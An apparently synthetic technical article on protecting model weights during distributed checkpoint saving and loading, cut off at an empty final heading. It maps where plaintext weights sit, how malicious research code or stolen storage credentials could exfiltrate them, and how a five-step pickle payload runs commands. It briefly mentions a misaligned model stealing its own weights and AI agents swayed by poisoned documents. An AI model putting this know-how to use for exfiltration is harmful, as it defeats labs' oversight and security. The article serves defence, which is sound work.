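# Keeping plaintext model weights out of research code when training checkpoints are saved and loaded

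## What a training checkpoint contains and who can read it

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state, complete enough for the run to resume after a crash or a planned stop. For a large language model, nearly all of this data consists of the weights and the optimizer state. The weights are the billions or trillions of parameters that training adjusts, and they encode what the model has learned. The optimizer state is the running record that the training algorithm keeps about each weight to decide how far to move it next.

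Anyone who can read a model's plaintext (unencrypted) weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things a thief would need: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

Training runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic and hold the weights in their own memory. Accelerators plug into hosts, ordinary computers with a CPU, main memory and an operating system. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an infrastructure company's account of a months-long production run, describes a cluster of 63 hosts with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each. No single chip can hold the state of a large model, so a distributed job splits it among numbered processes, called ranks, usually one per accelerator. Each rank holds and saves its own part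 of the state, called its shard.

### The size of a checkpoint, and the second copy of the model inside it

Most of a checkpoint is optimizer state. Language-model training predominantly relies on Adam and similar optimizers, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a study of checkpointing, and a run cannot restart properly without the figures they keep. For each weight *w*, Adam maintains a running average *m* of the gradient *g* (the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight) and a running average *v* of the gradient's square. Leaving out a small correction for the early steps, one update is:

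m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below one, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The averages *m* and *v* are the first and second moments.

Mixed-precision training adds another copy of the weights. Most of the arithmetic uses BF16, a 16-bit number format that accelerators multiply quickly. But a BF16 number has only about eight significant bits, so an update smaller than about one five-hundredth of a weight is lost to rounding. The optimizer therefore applies its updates to a master copy in FP32, a 32-bit format, and the training software rounds that copy to BF16 for the next step. For a model with one trillion parameters, the checkpoint's size adds up as follows, where a terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes.

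| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size | Enough to run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 2 | 2 TB | Yes |
| FP32 master weights | 4 | 4 TB | Yes, after rounding to BF16 |
| First moment | 4 | 4 TB | No |
| Second moment | 4 | 4 TB | No |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB | |

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a checkpointing system for large runs, also gives 14 bytes per parameter. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Setups vary, and Lockwood assumes 16 bytes in online notes on storage for training. At 14 bytes, the state alone would fill the memory of 73 of the B200 chips in Lablup's cluster, which have 192 GB each.

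A thief needs only 2 TB of the 14 TB, and can get the weights from either the BF16 copy or the FP32 master weights. The master weights are stored with the optimizer state and may look like bookkeeping to someone sorting files by sensitivity, but they are the model at higher precision. Restricting access to the model file therefore doesn't protect the model if the optimizer file is still readable. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Olmo-core, training software from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves the BF16 copy out of its checkpoints. It saves 12 bytes per parameter and rebuilds the BF16 weights from the FP32 ones on loading. In that form, a checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model takes 1,863 GiB (about 2 TB).

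### Why runs save so often

Large training runs are interrupted often. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The same paper reports that ByteDance detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance, cites measurements by Kokolis and colleagues in which the average time between failures was inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Lablup relays an estimate of about one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

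Each failure throws away the work since the last save, while each save costs time of its own. *SPARe* quotes a formula from Saxena and colleagues for the interval that keeps the system available for the largest share of the time:

T = S + √(S² + 2S(F + R))

where *S* is the time a save takes, *F* the time between failures and *R* the time a restart takes. Suppose a save takes one minute and a restart ten. With a failure every three hours, the best interval is about 20 minutes; with a failure every half hour, it is 10.

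Real training runs save checkpoints correspondingly often. Lablup's cluster was small by current standards and had 17 failures in 55 days, yet the company logged 406 bursts of checkpoint saving, about seven a day. *Optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for LLM training*, by the storage vendor VAST Data, surveyed 40 production runs on more than 1,024 GPUs each and found over 85,000 checkpoints, an average of more than 2,100 per run. The vendor has an interest in storage traffic, but the order of magnitude is what one would expect from the failure rates.

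One security risk of saving checkpoints this often is that it creates more copies of them. The TierCheck system of Han and colleagues keeps recent state in the host's own memory, in a neighboring machine's memory and in remote storage, because a process crash, a host failure and a rack power outage each destroy different copies. This is sound engineering for recovery, but RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as an attack vector in its own right.

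Saving checkpoints also makes theft harder to notice, because an operator watching for unusually large data flows will see several legitimate ones a day. During save bursts, Lablup measured an average write rate of 40 GB/s, or 16% of the storage system's 250 GB/s maximum. At that rate, a 14 TB checkpoint leaves the hosts in just under six minutes, and the 2 TB a thief needs would take 50 seconds.

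### Research code

Research code is the changing, mostly unvetted Python that researchers and AI agents write to run experiments. In a training run it can define the model, feed it data, compute the loss and alter the optimizer, and it often extends to lower-level parts of the training system. The Olmo-core team, for example, wrote its own GPU kernels (the small programs that run on the accelerator), optimizer sharding scheme and checkpoint format. Tao and colleagues also describe six optimizations that they tried but did not adopt. A review strict enough to stop a state attacker would have had to vet those six as well, because even a failed experiment has full access while it runs.

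Much of a training program is third-party code. Python doesn't isolate modules within a process, so any package the program imports, directly or indirectly, can inspect the process's objects and memory. AI tools add to the amount of code. Tao and colleagues report using them to help develop the codebase and kernels and to manage experiments, while keeping responsibility for the results. An agent can write more code in a day than a security engineer can read, and a poisoned document or package can influence what it writes.

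Checkpoint weights ordinarily pass through the same process as the research code on their way to storage, because the training program calls the checkpoint library from its own process. For example, the NVIDIA training system in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), whose test models include an internal one with two trillion parameters, saves checkpoints with Megatron Core, a training library. Megatron Core's distributed checkpointing builds on the checkpoint library of PyTorch, the common Python framework for machine learning.

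A reviewer also can't easily tell theft from research by what the code does. TierCheck intercepts the optimizer's internal saving routine, copies the data as it passes and sends the copy to another machine. Malicious code would do the same with a different destination address. A defense against a state attacker cannot assume that research code is harmless, even though most of it surely is.

### Four adversaries

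Research code is one of four adversaries that could read a checkpoint, each from a different position. The table shows what each can access if the system encrypts nothing.

| Adversary | Position | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or compromised research code | Inside the training process, usually on every rank | The weights in that process, before any file exists, and any stored checkpoint that the process's credentials open |
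| Compromised host operating system | Beneath every process on a host | The main memory of all programs on that host, including weights on their way to storage and any keys in memory |
| Storage administrator, or thief with a stolen storage credential | At the storage system, with no access to the hosts | Finished checkpoint files, current and old |
| Network eavesdropper | On a cable or switch | Shards in transit to storage or to another machine |

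All four have counterparts among the 38 attack vectors that RAND compiled from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts. The nearest counterparts for research code are deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain and flaws in third-party code. An attacker typically takes over an operating system through a software vulnerability. This may be a zero-day, which the vendor does not yet know about, and RAND advises assuming that capable actors have several zero-days at a time. A storage credential can leak, or an administrator can take a bribe. The administrator may not work for the lab. For example, VAST Data supplied the storage for Lablup's cluster and was one of five organizations sharing a single monitoring pipeline there.

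RAND found that experts agreed fairly closely on how feasible software exploits and stolen credentials are, but disagreed widely about a category that includes wiretaps, where there is little public evidence. Their estimates for exploits and stolen credentials therefore deserve more trust.

Distinguishing these four positions prevents the common mistake of calling a checkpoint "encrypted" without specifying which attacker the encryption stops. An encrypted connection to storage stops an eavesdropper but doesn't protect the weights from research code, which reads them before they are sent. A serious attacker would also combine positions, for instance by using a malicious package to get into the training process and then a zero-day to take over the host it runs on.

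### Security levels and Weight Enclaves

How much of this a lab must defend against depends on who wants the model. RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions.
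- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world.

For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark of measures that includes everything from the levels below. At SL3, code that accesses the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. An ordinary training program does not meet this standard, even though SL3 is meant for criminals and disgruntled employees rather than nation-states. A co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI labs on security, said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

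RAND offered its benchmarks for calibration and said it was not attempting a full standard. It also judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Its experts disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The Task Force has since tried to turn the top level into requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026. It is an overlay, a set of additions to an existing US government catalog of security controls. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the operation with a budget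 of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

The draft's central measure is the Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a lab's SL5 network, which itself has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single building complex and houses the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models' weights for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into model internals. Only tested and signed code may run there, and interactive coding is forbidden. The draft also limits how much data can leave and sets rules for the accelerators. Experiments that AI models write and execute run elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments. Thiergart and colleagues expect such experiments to be a primary use of the whole system. They also count a misaligned model that tries to steal its own weights as a form of insider threat, though this version of the draft contains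 no measures specific to it.

The draft is a proposal, and work to implement it has barely begun. MATS, a research training program, says the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled a talk on the overlay for a July workshop, along with one on a RAND standard for SL3.

Weight Enclaves require training to run inside an enclave, where all code must be tested and signed, but researchers write new, unvetted Python every day to improve training. A lab could vet every change and accept the delay, or it could try to build a system in which unvetted code can start, save and resume a training run without ever being able to read the weights. Saving and loading are a natural place to try this, because neither request depends on the value of any weight. A program needs only the checkpoint's name to request a save at step 40,000 and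 later a restart from that save.

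## How a distributed save moves weights from accelerators to storage

A training program can request a save without reading any weights, but in PyTorch the same program also does the saving. It uses Distributed Checkpoint (DCP), a part of PyTorch that each rank runs inside its own training process. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), a reference page last updated in July 2026, lists the calls in order. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem* shows what happens to the data between those calls in version 2.7.

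Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the previous section trains on a cluster the size of Lablup's, with 504 GPUs in 63 hosts, and the training software divides the 14 TB of state evenly. Each rank then holds about 28 GB, including 4 GB of BF16 weights. The eight ranks on one host together hold 222 GB.

### One save, step by step

A save starts when the training program passes DCP a state dict, a Python dictionary that maps names to the objects to be saved. Most of these objects are tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold weights and optimizer state. The dictionary normally contains references to tensors in accelerator memory, so building it copies nothing. But building it does run research code, because DCP calls a `state_dict` method on every object that has one, and the training program often supplies that method. In the PyTorch tutorial *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint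 (DCP)*, by Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues, the user writes a small wrapper class whose method collects the model's and optimizer's tensors. Anyone who can edit that class gets every tensor on the rank, labeled by name, each time the run saves.

Next, each rank makes a local plan that lists the name, shape and number format of each tensor it will write, and where the rank's piece belongs within the whole tensor. These entries describe the weights without containing them, so ranks can exchange them without exposing the model. But a plan also has a free-form field for extra data. In a PyTorch example, a custom planner fills this field on every rank, and the coordinator gathers the contents into the checkpoint's metadata. A security design that treats plans as harmless would have to remove or check this field.

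The coordinator, rank 0 by default, merges the local plans. It can drop duplicates when several ranks hold the same tensor, and it gives each rank a prefix for its file names. It receives no weights from the other ranks. During planning, the plaintext weights are still only in the accelerators' memory, where they stay for the whole run.

When writing begins, each rank's training process copies its tensors from the accelerator into host memory, smallest first. Version 2.7 keeps every copied tensor in a dictionary until the file is finished, even though only an alternative file format, safetensors, needs the dictionary. By default each rank writes a single file, so its host copy grows to the full 28 GB by the end of the save. The process tries to copy only about 10 MB ahead of what it has written, so without the dictionary a host with eight ranks should hold about 80 MB of plaintext at a time.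 After the save, Python releases the memory without overwriting it, and a compromised operating system may still find weights there.

The process serializes each tensor with `torch.save`, which turns it into bytes with a short description of its shape and format. It then appends the result to the rank's file, such as `__17_0.distcp` for rank 17. DCP encrypts nothing at this point, although a lab could add encryption through an experimental hook. In a blocking save, training stops until every rank has finished writing, which would take almost six minutes at the rate Lablup measured.

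If the destination is a mounted file system, the data usually also passes through the page cache, spare main memory in which the operating system keeps recently used file contents. By default, DCP makes the operating system flush each file to permanent storage before the save can succeed. Flushing doesn't empty the cache, so the plaintext can remain in the host's memory until something else needs the space.

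Last, the coordinator collects the position and length of every saved item and writes them to a file named `.metadata`. The file uses pickle, Python's format for storing objects, and loading a pickle file can run code. The coordinator writes to a temporary file and then renames it, so a finished `.metadata` file marks a complete checkpoint. The file lists the name, shape and number format of every tensor but holds no weights. The names and shapes reveal much of the model's architecture, which a thief would need in addition to the weights.

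A save writes the index last, so if a rank crashes halfway through, the directory contains finished `.distcp` files but no new `.metadata` index file. The training software treats that checkpoint as incomplete, but the files still contain real weights. Large runs fail every few hours, so a lab that tracks its checkpoints by their index files could accumulate plaintext weights that are missing from its inventory.

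### Staging

A blocking save leaves accelerators idle, so the save is usually split into two steps. The first step, staging, copies the state from accelerator memory to host memory. Training then resumes while a background thread or process writes the copy to storage. *Optimizing Checkpointing Efficiency with PyTorch DCP*, by Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues, gives times of a few seconds for staging modern models and tens to hundreds of seconds for writing, depending on the storage system.

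In a test that trained Llama 3 8B on 64 H100 GPUs with TorchTitan, PyTorch's example code for large training runs, 100 steps took about 270 seconds without checkpoints. A blocking save added nearly 50 seconds. An asynchronous save added less than half a second, plus about 2.2 seconds of slowdown over the next ten steps. The slowdown occurred because the background thread ran in the same process as the researchers' code, and Python's global interpreter lock lets only one thread in a process run Python code at a time.

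An asynchronous save must copy all the weights before training changes them. A blocking save can copy and write one tensor at a time, because the weights don't change until it finishes. During an asynchronous save, training resumes before the write is done, and the optimizer overwrites the weights at the end of the next step. All 28 GB must therefore be in host memory by then and stay there until the write is done. Pasqualin and colleagues warn in the tutorial that this raises host memory use by the size of the whole checkpoint, summed over all ranks. In the example, that is a second 14 TB in plaintext.

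The dictionary in version 2.7 makes blocking and asynchronous saves more alike, since a blocking save also ends up with a full copy. But a blocking save builds its copy gradually and completes it only at the end, whereas an asynchronous save holds a full copy from the start, while research code is running.

Current versions of PyTorch have a component named `DefaultStager`, introduced in version 2.9, which moves even the copying to a background thread. Its defaults turn on two kinds of host memory:

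- Pinned memory is memory that the operating system may not move or swap out to disk. An accelerator can copy into it faster.
- Shared memory is memory that several processes can access at once. It lets a separate process write the checkpoint without another copy.

These defaults apply when a program creates the stager itself. If it only calls `async_save` with a destination, PyTorch creates a stager with these options off. The difference mainly affects how long the plaintext stays in memory.

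| How the program saves | Host memory used for staging | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| `async_save` with only a destination | Ordinary | Until the write finishes |
| `async_save` with a file writer that has caching on | Pinned and reused | As long as the program keeps the writer, normally the whole run |
| `async_save` with its own `DefaultStager` | Pinned and shared, with cached buffers | Until the program closes the stager |

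Caching saves the time it takes to set up a pinned buffer. The tutorial says that the persistent buffer uses memory, but it also makes the weights harder to keep secret. The last saved state stays in the buffer until the next save overwrites it, so after the first save the host's memory always contains a recent checkpoint. According to PyTorch, programs must also close any stager they create, but the tutorial's example creates a new one at every save and never closes any. Code copied from the example relies on Python's memory management to release those buffers.

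Without caching, the plaintext copy stays in memory until the background write finishes. Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues (2025), engineers at Meta and the cloud company Crusoe, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,856 GPUs and cut the background time of an asynchronous save from about 436 seconds to about 67. Their goal was speed, but the change also shortens the exposure. If such a run saved every 20 minutes, a staged copy would be in memory about 36% of the time before the change and 6% after it. Caching the buffer would add a little more speed but raise the figure to 100%.

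How much these host copies matter depends on the attacker. They add little for malicious research code, which runs in a process that can already read the accelerator's memory at any time. They help a compromised operating system more, because it can read main memory directly instead of going through the accelerator's driver. They also limit the benefit of protecting only the accelerator, because a chip that blocked every unauthorized read would still leak the model if the save routine copied plaintext to the host.

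### Storage clients and the credentials they use

The storage client is the library and credentials that a process uses to read and write stored data. DCP chooses a client based on the destination. For an ordinary path, it uses the operating system's file functions. The path may lead to a local disk or to a shared file system mounted on the host, and the process's user account determines what it may open. For an address such as one in a cloud object store, DCP can use fsspec, a Python library with one interface for many kinds of storage. A lab with its own storage system can write its own back end.

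In Debian's copy of PyTorch 2.6 (*_fsspec_filesystem.py*), the training process passes the fsspec back end an address but no credentials. The client for that kind of storage has to find them elsewhere, typically in environment variables, in a configuration file or through a service on the host that issues temporary ones. Any other code in the process can find them in the same places. A malicious package can therefore open the same address with the same library and get the same access, without stealing a key or searching memory for one.

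That access normally covers the whole checkpoint. DCP puts every rank's file in one directory, and the file names follow a simple pattern. After a restart with a different number of GPUs, a rank may need pieces that several other ranks saved. The *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* describes the same arrangement for NVIDIA's software, in which each rank can read other ranks' files when the layout changes. Letting every rank read the directory is the simplest policy, and it also makes these restarts work.

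The credential undoes whatever protection came from dividing the model. In the example, malicious code on one rank can take only 28 GB from its own accelerator, or one part in 504, but with the credential it can read all 14 TB and any older checkpoints in the same place. It can also read them slowly, days later, from a process that isn't training anything, as long as the credential is valid.

DCP makes it awkward to give the training process a write-only credential. Before writing, each rank checks whether a `.metadata` file already exists. At the end, the coordinator renames the temporary index. Most object stores have no rename operation, so the client copies the object and deletes the original, and copying requires read permission. A lab could limit that permission to the coordinator and to the index file, which holds no weights, and let the other ranks write without reading. Restarting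 is a harder problem, because the same training program then has to load the checkpoint.

The fsspec client can also delete files, and DCP uses this to remove a partly written file after an error. An attacker with the same rights could destroy a run's checkpoints as well as read them. Theft is the greater worry here, but sabotage also matters when a run has taken months of computing time.

### Why server-side storage encryption doesn't help here

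Many storage systems encrypt what they store, and an administrator can truthfully describe the checkpoints in them as encrypted at rest. With server-side encryption, a save goes as follows:

1. The training process sends its shard to the storage system, usually over an encrypted connection.
2. The storage system decrypts the connection and has the shard in plaintext.
3. It encrypts the shard with a key that it controls and writes the result to disk.

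When the system receives a read request, it checks the credential, decrypts the shard and sends it back. The encryption protects the weights from someone who removes a disk, but not from research code or a thief with a stolen credential, because the system decrypts the shard for any request with valid permission.

Some systems keep the encryption key in a separate service, so reading a checkpoint requires permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. This can stop a storage administrator who has no rights to the key from reading the weights. But the training process needs both permissions to resume after a failure, and research code running in that process has them too. Keeping plaintext from the storage system requires encrypting the shard before it leaves the host. Research code can still read the shard unless it is encrypted before that code has access to it, which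 in an ordinary PyTorch program means before the shard exists as a tensor in the process.

### Gathering on rank 0 or saving by shard

The older way to save a distributed model is to gather all of it on one rank, usually rank 0, and write it from there. This is simple and produces a file that any program can load. Pasqualin and colleagues explain in the TorchTitan post that it is also slow, because it uses only one rank's connection to storage. PyTorch reports that distributed checkpointing cut save times from almost half an hour to under five minutes, and that asynchronous saving then cut them to under 30 seconds. At a trillion parameters, gathering is hardly possible, because few hosts have the 14 TB of memory it would need.

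Gathering the weights puts the whole model in plaintext in one process on one host, where malicious code can take all of it without a storage credential. However, only that process needs permission to write, and a lab could focus on protecting a single host. Saving by shard spreads the plaintext over 504 processes, each of which holds only its part of the model but normally has a storage credential.

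Sharding gives limited protection against research code because all the ranks run the same program, so a malicious package that gets into one gets into all of them. Each copy of the package can send out its own rank's 28 GB, and the thief can combine the shards later. The package could also use PyTorch's own tools to assemble the weights. The option `full_state_dict` makes the ranks exchange their shards and build complete tensors. Combined with a second option that moves the result to host memory, it leaves the full state on rank 0 alone. The function `dcp_to_torch_save` converts a finished DCP directory into one ordinary PyTorch file. Both tools have legitimate uses, such as preparing a model for evaluation, so a reviewer would have no reason to find either suspicious.

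Some training setups don't fully divide the weights. In plain data parallelism, each rank trains on different data with its own full copy of the model. In hybrid schemes, ranks form groups, and each group splits one full copy among its members. An attacker then needs access to only one rank or one group to steal the whole model. Sharding still makes theft harder for an attacker who has to break into each host separately, perhaps physically.

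### Megatron Core and Orbax

Megatron Core, the NVIDIA library from the previous section, changes how DCP divides up the work but not where the plaintext goes. When several ranks hold copies of the same weights, it splits the writing between them. It saves in DCP's format by default and adds two files. `metadata.json` records the format and its version, and `common.pt` holds anything that the program hasn't marked as part of a sharded tensor. Only rank 0 writes `common.pt`. Under NVIDIA's rules, a weight tensor that a researcher forgot to mark would end up in `common.pt`, even though that file looks like it's meant for settings.

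By default, Megatron Core also adds two processes per rank to a save, each writing its own file. In the example cluster, that means 1,008 more processes handle plaintext. For asynchronous saves, NVIDIA's `core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.state_dict_saver` divides DCP's procedure into planning, saving and finalization, and runs the saving step in the background. NVIDIA uses the extra processes to speed up saves, and they don't by themselves keep plaintext away from the training program, which still has the tensors it passed to them. Still, Megatron Core offers a convenient place to separate the steps, because only saving needs the tensors themselves, and the other two steps can work from descriptions of them.

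Programs written in JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, commonly save checkpoints with a library named Orbax. Like PyTorch, Orbax has an asynchronous checkpointer written in Python, which a training program imports like any other package. The basic problem is therefore the same, although the formats and function names differ.

### Copies outside the checkpoint directory

A lab could encrypt every file in its checkpoint directory and still have plaintext copies elsewhere. The largest are replicas in the memory of other hosts. Reading 14 TB back from storage takes minutes, so some systems, such as TierCheck, also keep the latest state in the main memory of the host and a neighboring host, where a restarted process can read it quickly.

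Suppose each of the 63 hosts keeps its own 222 GB and a copy of one neighbor's. An attacker who breaks into a host then gets two hosts' worth of weights, and can assemble the whole model from as few as 32 hosts instead of 63. This helps an attacker who must bribe people or tamper with machines one at a time, but not one who can compromise every host through a single software flaw.

Replicas also last longer than a staged copy. The system keeps each replica until a newer one replaces it, so that one is always available if a failure occurs. From the first save onward, the neighbor's memory therefore always holds plaintext weights. They arrive over the network between hosts, which many clusters leave unencrypted for speed. The storage system doesn't log this transfer, and its encryption doesn't protect it. A lab that encrypts its checkpoints needs to encrypt its replicas as well, under the same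 rules about who can decrypt them.

The operating system can make further copies of the weights without any request from the training program. If main memory runs short, it may move ordinary memory, including a staged checkpoint, to swap space on a local disk. It can't do this with pinned memory. When a process crashes, the operating system may also write the process's memory to a file called a core dump, so that engineers can find the cause. On a run that fails every few hours, core dumps could often put weights on local disks, and engineers may then attach the dumps to bug reports. A lab can turn off both swap and core dumps on training hosts, though this makes debugging somewhat harder.

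The table lists the places where plaintext is stored or passes through when a lab has added no encryption of its own. "Host OS" means anyone who controls the host's operating system.

| Place | Plaintext there | Who can read it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The rank's full share of the state | Code in the training process; host OS, through the driver | The whole run |
| Link between accelerator and host | The share in transit | Host OS; someone with a tap on the hardware | Seconds when staging; up to the whole write in a blocking save |
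| Host memory, blocking save | A growing copy, complete at the end in version 2.7 | Code in the training process; host OS | Until the rank's file is finished, and possibly after release |
| Host memory, asynchronous save | A full copy of the share | Code in the training process; host OS; any process that shares the memory | Until the write finishes, or as long as the program keeps a cached buffer |
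| Extra writer processes | The part each one writes | Code in those processes; host OS | Until the write finishes |
| Rank 0, if the program gathers the state | The whole model | Code in that process; host OS | Until rank 0 has written and released it |
| Network between hosts | Shards on their way to rank 0 or to a neighbor | Eavesdropper, unless the lab encrypts the link | Seconds to minutes per transfer |
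| Neighboring host's memory | A replica of another host's state | Host OS there; the process that keeps the replica | Until a newer replica replaces it |
| Page cache | Recently written or read checkpoint files | Host OS; processes with permission to read the files | Until the operating system reuses the memory |
| Swap space and core dumps | Any weights in the memory that the operating system wrote out | Host administrators; anyone who obtains the disk or the dump | Until deletion, and often after it |
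| Network to storage | Every shard | Eavesdropper, unless the connection is encrypted | The length of the write |
| Storage system's memory | Every shard, before server-side encryption and after decryption | Someone who controls the storage system | While it handles the request, or longer if it caches the data |
| Finished checkpoint files | All shards | Anyone with a credential that can read the directory; without server-side encryption, also anyone who takes the disks | Until deletion |
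| Files from failed saves | The shards that ranks wrote before the failure | The same people as for finished files | Until someone finds and deletes them |

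## How a checkpoint is loaded, and how a checkpoint file can run code

Loading a checkpoint returns the weights to the training process, where research code can read them again. Some checkpoint formats also contain instructions that the loading process executes, so anyone who can write such a file may be able to take over the program that loads it.

### One load, step by step

The training program has to build the model and allocate its tensors on the accelerators before it can load a checkpoint. DCP fills these existing tensors instead of creating new ones. The program passes DCP a state dict listing the tensors, along with the checkpoint's location. As in a save, DCP first calls each object's `state_dict` method. After reading the data, it calls `load_state_dict`, according to PyTorch, so research code can run just before the weights are loaded and again right after.

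Each rank then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the `.metadata` index to find the saved pieces.
2. It compares the index with its own state dict and makes a plan: which saved pieces it needs, which part of each, and where that part belongs in its own tensor.
3. It sends the plan to the coordinator, which may change it. By default, the coordinator returns every plan unchanged.
4. It opens each file in the plan, goes to the position of each piece and turns the bytes back into a tensor in host memory.
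5. It cuts out the part it needs, checks that the shape matches and copies the numbers into the waiting tensor on the accelerator.

When loading, version 2.7 handles one piece at a time, so a rank has no more than about two pieces in host memory. During a save, the amount in memory grows to the full 28 GB. But the files also pass through the operating system's page cache, where they can stay much longer.

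Steps 1 to 3 use only names, shapes and positions, so research code could run them without access to the weights. Steps 4 and 5 handle plaintext. A lab could move those two steps into a trusted process, and research code would then have no access to the storage credential or the host copy. But the weights would still end up in tensors that the training program allocated, and any code in that program can copy them back to the host with one call.

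### Loading onto a different number of ranks

Runs often restart on fewer accelerators, for example because a host has failed. DCP then has to reshard the checkpoint, dividing the saved tensors differently. Suppose four ranks saved a 12-row tensor in equal pieces. Rank 0 wrote rows 0–2 to `__0_0.distcp`, rank 1 wrote rows 3–5 to `__1_0.distcp`, and so on. After the restart, three ranks need four rows each.

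| New rank | Rows it needs | Pieces it reads | Rows it keeps from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–3 | `__0_0.distcp` (rows 0–2) and `__1_0.distcp` (rows 3–5) | 0–2 and 3 |
| 1 | 4–7 | `__1_0.distcp` (rows 3–5) and `__2_0.distcp` (rows 6–8) | 4–5 and 6–7 |
| 2 | 8–11 | `__2_0.distcp` (rows 6–8) and `__3_0.distcp` (rows 9–11) | 8 and 9–11 |

The plan for new rank 1 has two entries. The rank skips the first row of the piece that starts at row 3 and takes the next two. It also takes the first two rows of the piece that starts at row 6. PyTorch 2.7 reads each piece whole and then discards the rows it doesn't need, so the three ranks read 18 rows to load 12.

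The same thing happens at full scale. Suppose the example cluster loses one of its 63 hosts and resumes on the other 62, with every tensor split evenly across all ranks. Each of the 496 remaining ranks needs parts of two old pieces of every tensor, and together they read about 28 TB to load a 14 TB checkpoint. This ordinary restart would set off any alarm that triggers when someone reads more than one checkpoint's worth of data.

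A trusted process could give each rank exactly the rows in its plan, and no access to the files themselves, because the index and the new layout determine every read in advance. If the lab encrypts the files, the encryption has to allow reads from the middle of a file.

### Pickle files are programs

DCP's index is a pickle file, which holds a sequence of instructions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Python rebuilds the saved object by running these instructions on a small interpreter. Most are harmless because they only put a number or a piece of text on a stack, or combine items from the stack into a list or dictionary. But one kind of instruction imports any Python function by name, and another calls it.

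Pickle needs these instructions because many objects are more than numbers and text. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file, and Python calls the function during the load to rebuild the object. Nothing in the format requires the function to rebuild anything. An attack takes five instructions:

1. Import `os.system`, the Python function that runs a shell command.
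2. Put the text of a command on the stack.
3. Wrap the text as a list of arguments.
4. Call the function.
5. Stop.

The command runs before the load finishes, with all the permissions of the process that opened the file. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, because pickle is working as designed. If the attacker puts the first four instructions before those of a real checkpoint, the file runs the command and then loads normally.

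Attackers use this in practice. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that steal credentials or give an outsider remote control of the machine. They also found that 44.9% of the site's popular repositories (those with at least 1,000 downloads a month) contained pickle files in March 2025.

Many organizations scan pickle files for suspicious instructions before loading them. This works only if the scanner reads a file the same way as the program that later loads it. Pickle has no official specification, and Python includes three implementations of it. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) ran randomly generated files through all three and found 14 differences, four of which an attacker could use to get a malicious file past a scanner. A state attacker can also obtain the common scanners and adjust a file until it passes.

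Kellas and colleagues instead built a loader that analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models legitimately need, and blocks the rest. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An attacker might still do damage by combining permitted functions. Such a tool makes sense for people who download models from strangers, but an AI lab chooses the format of its own checkpoints, so it can avoid the problem.

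### Where DCP still uses pickle

In PyTorch's normal file format, `torch.save` writes an archive in which a pickle file, `data.pkl`, describes the objects and separate entries hold the raw numbers, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026). The pickle file is small, and the numbers make up most of the archive. DCP stores each tensor this way. How dangerous each part is depends on how DCP loads it.

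| Part of the checkpoint | How DCP loads it | Can it run code by design? |
|---|---|---|
| `.metadata` index | Python's own `pickle.load`, on every rank (version 2.7) | Yes |
| Tensors | `torch.load` in its restricted mode (version 2.7) | No |
| Other objects, such as settings and counters | `torch.load`, called by the planner | Yes, if the planner turns the restricted mode off |

The index is the easiest target because it's a small file that every rank reads before anything else. An attacker who replaces it can run code in all 504 processes of the example cluster. An administrator can impose the restricted mode on every call to `torch.load` by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, but in version 2.7 this doesn't protect the index, because DCP doesn't use `torch.load` to read it.

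For objects other than tensors, the safety of loading depends largely on the planner, the component that decides where loaded data goes. A training program can supply its own planner. The current documentation includes a sample planner that renames entries, but its code also turns off the restricted mode. A researcher who copies the sample therefore brings back unrestricted pickle, even though renaming entries doesn't require it.

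### Flaws in the restricted mode

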